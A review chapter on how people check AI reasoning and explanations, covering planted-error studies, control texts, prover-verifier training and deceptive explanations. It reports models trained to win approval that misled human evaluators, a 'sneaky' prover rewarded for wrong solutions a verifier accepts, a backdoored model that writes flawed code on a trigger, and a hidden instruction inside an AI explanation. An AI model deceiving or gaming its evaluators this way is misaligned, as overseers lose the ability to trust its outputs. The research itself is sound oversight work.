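A reader who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to find a wrong step in the reasoning behind it. This is hard to measure on ordinary model output, because someone first has to establish which steps are wrong. Researchers therefore often plant an error by changing one step in correct reasoning, then ask people to find it.

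OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a simple problem that can illustrate this kind of experiment. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Finding the father's age takes two steps: 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45. An experimenter could change the first step to 3 × 3 = 6 and ask readers whether the solution contains an error, where it is and whether it changes the answer. The experimenter must also decide whether to carry the mistake into the second step. If so, the answer becomes 30. If not, the second step uses a 9 that appears nowhere else, and a reader can notice the mismatch without checking any multiplication.

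Detection means reporting that a solution contains an error, and localisation means naming the step that contains it. A reader who independently works out that the father is 45 can detect an error in a solution that ends in 30 without reading the steps. Localisation requires reading them and is harder to get right by luck, since a random guess among four steps is right a quarter of the time.

Some of the solutions must contain no error, because a person who reports an error every time will detect all the planted ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of these error-free solutions in which people report an error. Subtracting this rate from the detection rate shows how well people distinguish solutions with errors from those without, as with discrimination in a checking test.

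### Six ways of presenting a solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) used planted errors to compare six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. GPT-5 solved arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that combine facts from several passages. The researchers kept 27 problems that it got right in every format, and planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in 42 solutions to nine of them. Fifty students each looked for errors in six solutions to one of these nine problems, one in each format. Some of the solutions were altered and some were intact. The students later rated the formats on a different problem.

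| Format | Errors detected | Right step, if they named one | False alarms | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
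| A series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Participants detected 94% of the planted errors overall, with little difference between formats. The design probably made detection easier, because each participant saw the same problem in six formats and an altered step could stand out against the intact versions. Lim and colleagues also counted the response "I cannot determine" as a detection when there was an error and as a false alarm when there wasn't.

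Participants' success at locating the error varied much more between formats. They found the right step in 21 of 24 altered solutions in the ordinary step-by-step format, but in only 12 of 24 that began with a plan. That gap is too large to dismiss as chance, even in a study this small. Recognising the kind of error was harder still, and none of the 12 people who found the right step in a planned solution classified the error correctly.

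Lim and colleagues emphasise a different result, that the formats people prefer cause more false alarms. The evidence for this is weak. People raised 5 false alarms in 24 intact solutions with subproblems, and 2 in 26 with step-by-step reasoning. The mix of tasks also differed between formats, because the researchers planted errors in the passage questions only for the subproblem and template formats.

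Participants' preferences were less misguided than the paper suggests. Thirteen of the 50 found the planned format most helpful overall, while 11 chose step-by-step reasoning and 11 chose subproblems. Subproblems also received the most votes for making errors easy to locate, and participants located errors well in that format. The planned format is a better example of a mismatch between preference and performance, since it was the most popular overall but among the worst for locating errors.

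Participants leaned towards verifying the reasoning in every format, although the paper also warns of high trust combined with low willingness to verify. Their average answers ranged from 1.84 to 2.64 on a scale where 1 meant they would definitely verify it and 3 meant they were unsure.

More structure may help with tasks other than finding errors. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) converted long reasoning texts into interactive diagrams that group the steps into phases. In a study of 18 people, participants understood the model's reasoning more accurately from the diagrams than from the raw text, and felt it took less effort. Knowing that a model made a plan, tried two approaches and then checked its work helps people follow its strategy, but it won't reveal a wrong multiplication in the second approach.

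### Errors in reasoning about moral judgements

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, chose moral judgements because readers have their own opinions about these but can't easily verify the answer, as they could by recalculating a step in an arithmetic problem. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. For half of the items, the verdict matched the label in a published collection of moral scenarios.

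The reasoning was either intact or had one planted flaw: a missing important step, a step that contradicted another, or a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Planted flaw | Reported an error | With a right verdict | With a wrong verdict | Agreement | Trust |
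|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest to notice. Planting one raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 percentage points over the 15.5% who reported one in intact reasoning, compared with 54 points for contradictions and 51 for invented details. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing step.

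Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw gave higher average ratings for agreement (4.08) and trust (3.12) than those who reported an error (3.30 and 1.99). The ratings from people who missed the flaw were close to those for intact reasoning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive. Participants answered the question about errors first, so having just reported one could also have lowered their ratings.

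The effect of the verdict is more informative, because the researchers controlled whether it was right. People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even in intact reasoning. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rates for omissions, contradictions and invented details were 27, 51 and 47 points with a right verdict, and 21, 55 and 51 points with a wrong one. With roughly 100 people in each group, the two sets of figures are too close to tell apart. A wrong verdict apparently made people readier to report an error without making them better at distinguishing flawed from intact reasoning.

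Some of these false alarms may also have been reasonable, because a reader who considers a verdict wrong has grounds to suspect a bad step in the reasoning behind it. Still, a reviewer who likes a conclusion is more likely to let flawed arguments for it through.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust barely changed. These averages appear to include reasoning without flaws, since the rates for the three flaws alone average about 58%. So confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct detections.

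### How training affects readability

Developers often train a small model on reasoning text written by a larger one. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the text that is best for this purpose is also the easiest for people to follow. The questions were about events that overlapped in time, such as where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. The researchers trained four small models on four kinds of text:

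- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning
- summaries of that reasoning by GPT-4o mini
- post-hoc explanations by GPT-4o mini
- short texts, generated by fixed rules, that named the type of question and the relevant fact

Training on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning gave the most accurate answers in three of the four models. Training on the rule-generated texts gave the least accurate answers. One hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then rated five examples. They rated the steps in the rule-generated texts easiest to follow (4.84 out of 5) and those in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning hardest (3.46). DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 4.65 for mental demand, and the rule-generated texts scored 2.31.

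*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports the same ratings, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. Participants in the study didn't have to find errors. They rated the long texts as tiring and confusing, which probably makes checking harder, but the ratings don't measure how many mistakes people would miss.

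Bhambri and colleagues trained models on rule-generated reasoning that was deliberately wrong, paired with correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B answered 63.9% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 52.9% after training on correct reasoning. The larger Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better after training on correct reasoning (82.0% against 79.3%). In one case, a small Llama model cited a man's work at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the relevant fact, then correctly answered that he had worked at the History Museum of Armenia. A reader who rejected the answer because of the bad step would have rejected a correct answer.

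### Training a model to be checkable

In an earlier experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) measured how well people could check solutions. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although its answers were usually still right.

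Their remedy was to train the model, which they call the prover, together with a verifier that had used about a thousandth of its computing power in initial training. The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score v(x, z). Let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. Ideally, the pair would meet two conditions:

completeness: c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem, where h is the helpful prover

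soundness: if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0, for every prover s of the same kind

The helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no similar prover can make the verifier accept an incorrect solution. Real models can only approximate these conditions.

Training alternated between the two models. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It was rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier judged correct. The next verifier was trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

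To test whether this also helped people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half of the solutions were correct, and the contractors made 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. When training included the verifier, contractors were about as accurate as they had been on the original model's solutions, but the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when training rewarded only correctness. The method therefore kept solutions from becoming harder to check, but did not make them easier to check than they had been at the start.

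The method requires problems with known answers, and the experiment covered only school mathematics. The solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover or ten thousand times smaller. As with Fok and Weld's maze, people can check a solution without knowing how the model found it.

### Training a model to win approval

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded solutions for being correct as well as convincing, whereas Wen and colleagues studied what happens when approval is the only goal. Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, language models from 2023 that are small by current standards. For reading questions, 35 people saw a long passage and the model's argument for one of two answers, and had three minutes to choose between the answers. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

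| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot replies | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The reward seems to have caused the increase, because the models misled people far less often when the researchers rewarded correctness instead. Inattention doesn't explain it, since people used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

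For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available instead of using people's judgments directly, because a pilot study had shown that people tended to check programs with a few simple tests. After this training, incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, whereas the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

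The arguments about reading passages changed in a similar way. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending option A and end up defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Training for approval can therefore remove self-contradiction, the clue that most often exposed wrong explanations in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues.

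### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors are probably easier to find than many real ones. Lim and colleagues put a single, clearly located mistake into solutions of about four steps, and people detected almost all of the mistakes. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved up to 70% of the models' wrong answers. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but an experimenter who edits one step usually leaves the surrounding text unchanged, whereas everything a model writes after an early mistake may be consistent with it.

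OpenAI's examples show how an error can become less obvious while the problem stays the same. In the first round of training, a sneaky solution to the problem about Shawna's father correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then stated that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, the solution calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first uses the wrong multiplier, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake. In a pilot study, people were worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. But the study had only ten participants, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed.

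Omissions raise a different problem, because a missing step is not always a mistake. People leave out what they expect the reader to supply, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing steps too obvious to mention. The researchers also asked a language model the same general question about factual or logical errors, and it detected 31% of the omissions. When the prompt defined the three kinds of flaw, the model detected 79%, with no increase in false alarms. People might also report more omissions if they knew that a missing step counted as an error.

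Park and colleagues argue that omissions are both the most common flaw in real reasoning and the hardest to detect. They used GPT-5.2 to examine reasoning from six models and report omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of it. But when they varied the instructions given to one of those models, GPT-5.2 itself, they found an error of any kind in only 19% to 26% of its reasoning. The judging prompt also had a 20% false-alarm rate on intact reasoning, so most of the errors in that smaller check could be false alarms, and it remains unclear how common omissions are.

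Wen and colleagues found direct evidence that results on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise in training. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier using the model's activations identified those programs with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing. On programs from the model trained to pass simple tests, a similar classifier did little better than guessing. The test used a classifier instead of human readers, but any method of finding errors that researchers have validated only on planted errors may have the same problem.

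Experiments that use models' own wrong solutions avoid this problem, but they usually measure only whether people notice an error, because nobody has recorded where each solution goes wrong. Experts could mark the first wrong step in each solution before other people read it. This would be slower than planting errors, and experts might disagree about omissions, but researchers could then measure how well people locate models' own mistakes.

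## Experiments with empty, mismatched and deceptive explanations

Most prediction and checking tests compare people who read an explanation with people who read none. If the readers do better or trust the system more, the cause may be the information in the explanation or just the presence of a text. Reading makes people spend longer on each item, and a system that gives reasons can seem more competent whatever the reasons are. People also performed better when they merely thought an AI was assisting them, according to *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish research centre FCAI.

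To separate these causes, researchers need another group that reads a control text. There are several kinds of control text, and the examples below use the lender's postcode model and the northern applicant who earns 3,600 a month and would repay 900.

| Group | What people read with the decision |
|---|---|
| No text | Only "Approved" |
| Empty explanation | "Approved, because the algorithm's calculations support approval" |
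| Mismatched explanation | The reasons the model gave for a different applicant |
| Bogus explanation | "Approved, because the repayment is only a quarter of the applicant's income", although income played no part |
| Deceptive explanation | An argument written to make a wrong decision look right, such as a case for approving someone who would repay half of their income |
| Real explanation | "Approved, because the applicant lives in the north" |

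With three groups, two subtractions split the overall gain:

effect of having text = result with control text − result with no text

effect of content = result with real text − result with control text

Suppose auditors predict 60 of 100 decisions correctly with no text, 66 with empty explanations and 68 with real ones. The usual comparison, between real explanations and no text, shows a gain of 8 points, but 6 of those come from having text and only 2 from the content. The two effects can also cancel out. If the three results are 60, 52 and 60, the usual comparison shows no gain, although the content adds 8 points.

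The split depends on which control text the researchers choose. A mismatched explanation has the length, tone and vocabulary of a real one, so it rules out more alternatives than an empty sentence does. (Researchers have run this comparison with language models as the readers.) But a mismatched explanation can also mislead readers, so the experiment still needs a no-text group. If auditors score 60 with no text and 50 with a mismatched explanation, a real explanation that leaves them at 60 beats the control by 10 points without helping them.

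Chance can also distort the split, because both subtractions use the control group's result. If that group happens to score 3 points too low, the experiment will overestimate the effect of the content by 3 points and underestimate the effect of having text by the same amount.

### Reasons without information

The idea of an empty explanation comes from an experiment that the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz published in 1978. A researcher approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The researcher gave some people no reason, others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush").

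*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) gives the results for the small request. Without a reason, 60% of people agreed, compared with 93% given the empty reason and 94% given the real one. The empty reason therefore raised agreement by 33 points, only 1 point less than the real reason did.

The empty reason lost this advantage when the researcher had 20 pages to copy. People then agreed more often if the reason was informative, according to Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script when little is at stake, complying if they hear any reason, and pay attention to the reason only when complying is a burden. Folkes published a partial replication and extension in 1985. Danry, Pataranutaporn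 and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, cite both studies as evidence that even poor explanations can influence what people do and believe.

Eiband and colleagues applied the design to software by giving 30 people a mock-up of a diet app. They asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose a few kilograms and whose least favourite food was salad. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and saw the level of certainty for each recommendation.

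For most statements about trust, the median answer was higher in the groups given empty or real explanations than in the group given no text. Eiband and colleagues concluded that empty explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. Not all the answers fit that conclusion. For the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median on a five-point scale was 3 with no text, 4 with empty text and 5 with real text, so adding real content seems to have raised the median as much as adding empty text did.

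The app recommended a salad from the lunch menu, so people's meal choices showed whether they followed its advice. Four of ten people chose the salad with empty text, four of ten with real text, and none with no text. The "empty" text did have some content, because it told users they would get the best result with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother, and three who refused it mentioned the same promise. The no-text group never read that promise, which could explain why the result resembles the photocopier result. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

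Eiband and colleagues recommended empty text as a standard baseline. They also considered it legitimate as a placeholder until a system has collected enough information to give a real explanation.

### Bogus explanations of song contest predictions

Unlike an empty sentence, a bogus explanation may be hard to tell from a real one, which is why Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) coined the term "bogus explanation" in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They asked 80 people to judge ten songs from the Eurovision Song Contests of 1980 to 1998, each of which had finished first or last. Participants saw the title, artist, country and lyrics, heard 20 seconds of music and decided which songs had won. They then saw predictions from an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. Half of the participants also read explanations of the predictions.

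The AI, ABBA-cadabra, did not exist, and a program used each participant's answers to produce predictions that were right for exactly half of the songs. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why the song would win or lose. For an Austrian entry, ChatGPT wrote that the chosen line showed "determination and perseverance". It also praised the singer's emotive delivery, although participants had learned that the AI used only the artist, country and lyrics.

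| | Predictions only | With bogus explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI | 63% | 70% |
| Disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer | 8% | 8% |
| The same, where the AI was right | 11% | 11% |
| The same, where the AI was wrong | 9% | 7% |
| People who switched at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Median stated trust (−2 to 2) | −0.55 (16 people) | −0.22 (15 people) |

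Spillner and colleagues report that people who read the explanations followed the AI slightly less but expressed more trust in it. The evidence for both findings is weak. The two groups switched at the same average rate, and the number of people who ever switched differed by three. Only 31 of the 80 people answered the trust questionnaire, and the median trust score was below zero in both groups, so those who read the explanations still distrusted the AI, just less than the others did. None of these differences was statistically significant.

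The groups also differed before anyone saw an explanation. The people who later read explanations had got more songs right and spent longer on them, and three of these people knew several of the songs. They may have been surer of their answers and so had less reason to change them.

Keeping one's own answers was the better policy with or without explanations, so the low switching rates don't show that people saw through the explanations. For example, if a participant had seven correct answers, the program contradicted three of them and corrected one of the three mistakes, so it was right in only one of their four disagreements. The comments suggest that people did not see through the explanations. Of the 23 readers who described them, only two called them implausible, though five thought the AI had too little information to be accurate. Nobody pointed out that some explanations cited details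 the AI could not have known.

The study had no empty, mismatched or faithful text, so it could not separate the effect of having text from the effect of its content. Spillner and colleagues planned to compare bogus explanations with faithful ones next, but their two later papers studied other questions.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. One of the AI's explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. They had little reason to read closely, since everyone had already chosen the right answer to that item and the AI agreed. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final decision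 when the AI agreed with them.

One group read sentences describing which facts had influenced a real, deliberately weakened classifier. When participants in this group with no experience of AI disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience switched less often but were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. The analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small, but it suggests that connecting an explanation to the model's decision does little to help people who respond mainly to the presence of text.

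*Not All Trust is the Same*, a 2026 follow-up by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, used the same kind of task with 300 people. Half made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and half saw the suggestion at once. In each half, some people also saw an explanation that highlighted three facts about the student. Explanations raised stated trust only among people who had decided first, as participants in the Eurovision study also did. Deciding first increased over-reliance in this task rather than protecting people from the AI's mistakes.

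The explanations in the 2026 study were close to bogus. The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance, including four wrong ones, and a program then selected the facts that best fitted each answer. But no group saw faithful explanations, so this study also lacks the comparison planned in 2023.

### Equal satisfaction, unequal learning

Empty explanations can persuade people without teaching them anything. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles about two tactics. A fork attacks two pieces at once, and a pin stops a piece from moving because that piece shields a more valuable one. During practice, a program recommended the best move whenever the player made a mistake. One group saw only the move. Another also read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read an informative one, such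 as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved test puzzles without help.

The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so someone who needed two moves and 50 seconds scored 1/√100, or 0.1. Higher scores were better.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, repeated the comparison with 189 people and a less familiar subject, the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the best age. The empty explanations added remarks such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative ones gave a usable rule, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. The test measured how many years people's choices were from the best age.

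| | No text | Empty | Informative | Effect of having text | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 | −0.008 (worse) | +0.027 (better) |
| Pension, average error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 | +0.18 (worse) | −0.53 (better) |

In both experiments, people who had read informative explanations did significantly better than people who had read empty ones. On the measures in the table, they did not do significantly better than people who had read nothing. This pattern fits the two effects partly cancelling, but chance may also have contributed, since an unusually low result with empty text would produce it too. In the pension experiment, the informative group beat both other groups on a second measure, a bonus that shrank with each year of error.

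In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the player gave up, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. They kept almost the same share in each group (56% to 57%), so the discarding probably did not create the difference between groups. But they seem to have treated the remaining 208 attempts as independent observations when they came from only 70 people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

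Satisfaction ratings distinguished the groups much less well. In the chess study, ratings of the practice session, the program and the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 30 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the ratings were equal. The pension study tested for equality directly and found that satisfaction with the program differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale between readers of empty and informative text. It could not establish the same for satisfaction with the practice session or for how much people thought the explanations had helped.

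People who made smaller errors in the pension test were more satisfied with their practice (a correlation of about 0.39). However, they gave these ratings after seeing their test results, and one of the statements they rated was that the practice had prepared them well, so they may have judged the practice by how the test went.

Both experiments measured what people learned about a subject, not about a model, so an explanation that did well in them might still not help people notice a bad rule like the lender's.

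### Explanations that defend wrong answers

A deceptive explanation is more a stress test than a control, because it measures how far a persuasive text can mislead people. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, write honest and deceptive explanations for the same news headlines. The deceptive ones gave reasons why true headlines were false or false headlines were true. In the main part of the experiment, 589 people rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could then revise their ratings. About half of the people saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while the others also saw GPT-3's reasons.

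| | Change in belief from a wrong label | Further change from a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The label alone did more than twice as much damage as the explanation added. No group received an empty explanation, so some of the added damage might have come from having any text after the label.

The explanations' logical validity did matter for false headlines. The researchers classified an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. Invalid deceptive explanations left belief in false headlines about 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. (One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase, but the coefficient and the rest of the text show a decrease.) Validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

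Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. The difference may also come from the rating scale, because deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings if most people began on the correct side of the scale. For example, someone who correctly rates a false headline at 2 can move down only one point after an honest explanation, but up three points after a deceptive one.

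Another 610 people rated trivia statements. The paper labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so both labels are wrong. This error is a reason for caution about the trivia part, but the main results do not depend on this item.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to write persuasive explanations for answers to exam questions. Each of 205 people saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7 and chose the main source of that trust. They chose the explanation in about 65% of cases, and their trust in those cases averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they chose their own knowledge, it averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

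The ratings of 4.59 and 4.53 are nearly equal partly because of how Fan and colleagues divided the cases. A person who spots a mistake will usually credit their own knowledge, so that case drops out of the explanation group, while the mistakes nobody noticed stay in. The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations. People might have given equally close ratings to bare answers to hard questions, so the ratings don't show that the explanations sustained the trust.

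*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a study from LUT University, found a similar pattern in explanations of hate-speech classifications. Participants trusted wrong classifications 96% to 98% as much as right ones, and could not reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

### When a bad explanation lowers trust or changes nothing

Papenmeier and colleagues found that random explanations did not win people over. They asked people to sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then to sort the same tweets again with a classifier's help. Each person was given a classifier that was right for 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, and saw either no explanation, the four words that had most influenced the classifier, or four words highlighted at random. After exclusions, 286 people remained, or about 32 in each of the nine groups.

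The table shows people's stated trust on a five-point scale and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one to agree with the classifier, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier accuracy | Measure | No highlights | Random words | Influential words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Stated trust | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 97% | Misled by the classifier | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| 76% | Stated trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
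| 76% | Misled by the classifier | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| 3% | Stated trust | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3% | Misled by the classifier | 9% | 7% | 7% |

For the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered stated trust by 0.4, while meaningful ones left it unchanged. Without the random group, highlights would have appeared to make no difference. With the best classifier, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were misled least. This comparison rests on very few cases, because a classifier that is right 97% of the time gives each person about one chance to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

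Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found that visual explanations had almost no effect of any kind. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces, most of them with the help of a model's guess. Some also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that influenced the model. The map was real, random or mismatched. The mismatched maps came from a second model. The researchers had trained it on photographs in which they made the brightness of the background depend on the person's age, so its maps often highlighted the wall behind the face.

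| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 |
| Guess and mismatched map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from a model with a name and a face ("Pat") | 8.0 |

The model's guess helped, but neither the differences between the maps nor the differences in how closely people followed the guess were significant. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it probably did not miss a large effect, but it could have missed a small one. The average error was the same with a friendly persona, which revealed nothing about how the model worked, as with the real maps.

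Participants rated even the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. Some noticed the fault and carried on anyway, including one who wrote that the model did badly at recognising faces but that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

### Why stated trust and behaviour differ

People's stated trust in an AI often doesn't match what they do. In the 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues, the two were only weakly correlated. This mismatch can arise even when people report their trust honestly and act sensibly. For example, someone who thinks an AI is right 60% of the time should follow it on a question where they have a 50% chance of being right themselves, and ignore it where they have an 80% chance, even though their opinion of the AI is the same in both cases.

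Questionnaires also tend to ask people to rate the whole system once, at the end. Someone who accepted every answer and someone who accepted only the right ones could both give it 4 out of 5, so neither a high nor a low rating shows whether people relied on the system too much. Fan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by collecting a rating for every answer, but they did not record whether people would have acted on each answer.

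Behavioural measures also have faults. In the Eurovision study, people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and many may have kept their answer only because they had committed to it. When people see the AI's answer first, agreement is hard to interpret because they might have chosen the same answer on their own. Despite these faults, a questionnaire is not a good substitute for counting which right and wrong answers people accept.

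### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement about control texts comes from measuring different things. An empty sentence can persuade someone to give up a place in a queue or accept a salad, but it can't teach anyone to recognise a fork in chess. Content can therefore matter very little in the photocopier experiment and a good deal in the chess experiment without the two results conflicting.

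The control texts also differed in how bad they looked. The diet app's sentences seemed unobjectionable, but random highlights in a tweet may skip the insult and mark "the", which gives readers a visible reason to doubt the system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Shymanski and colleagues consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as baselines, and distinguish them from empty ones. A comparison with random text mostly tests whether people notice nonsense, while one with fluent bogus text tests whether they can detect that a plausible explanation is unrelated to the decision.

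Visibly nonsensical maps had no significant effect in the age experiment, perhaps because people could look at the face, read the model's guess and ignore the map. People judging a headline have much less to go on. Deceptive reasons gave them new "facts" that they had no quick way to check, and those reasons moved their beliefs beyond the effect of the label. Sentences may also be harder to ignore than coloured pixels, since a sentence can give reasons for the answer. These experiments varied the task, the format and the quality of the control together, so they can't establish how much each contributed. To separate these effects, an experiment could give people the same answers with empty, mismatched, bogus and faithful sentences of equal length, on some questions they can check and some they can't.

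The effect of an empty explanation may also depend on how serious a mistake would be. The empty reason at the copying machine stopped working when the request grew from 5 pages to 20. Most experiments on AI explanations have involved low stakes, such as songs, tweets or small bonuses. Eiband and colleagues proposed testing whether empty explanations still increase trust when people face high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

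## Experiments in medical diagnosis, with doctors and lay people

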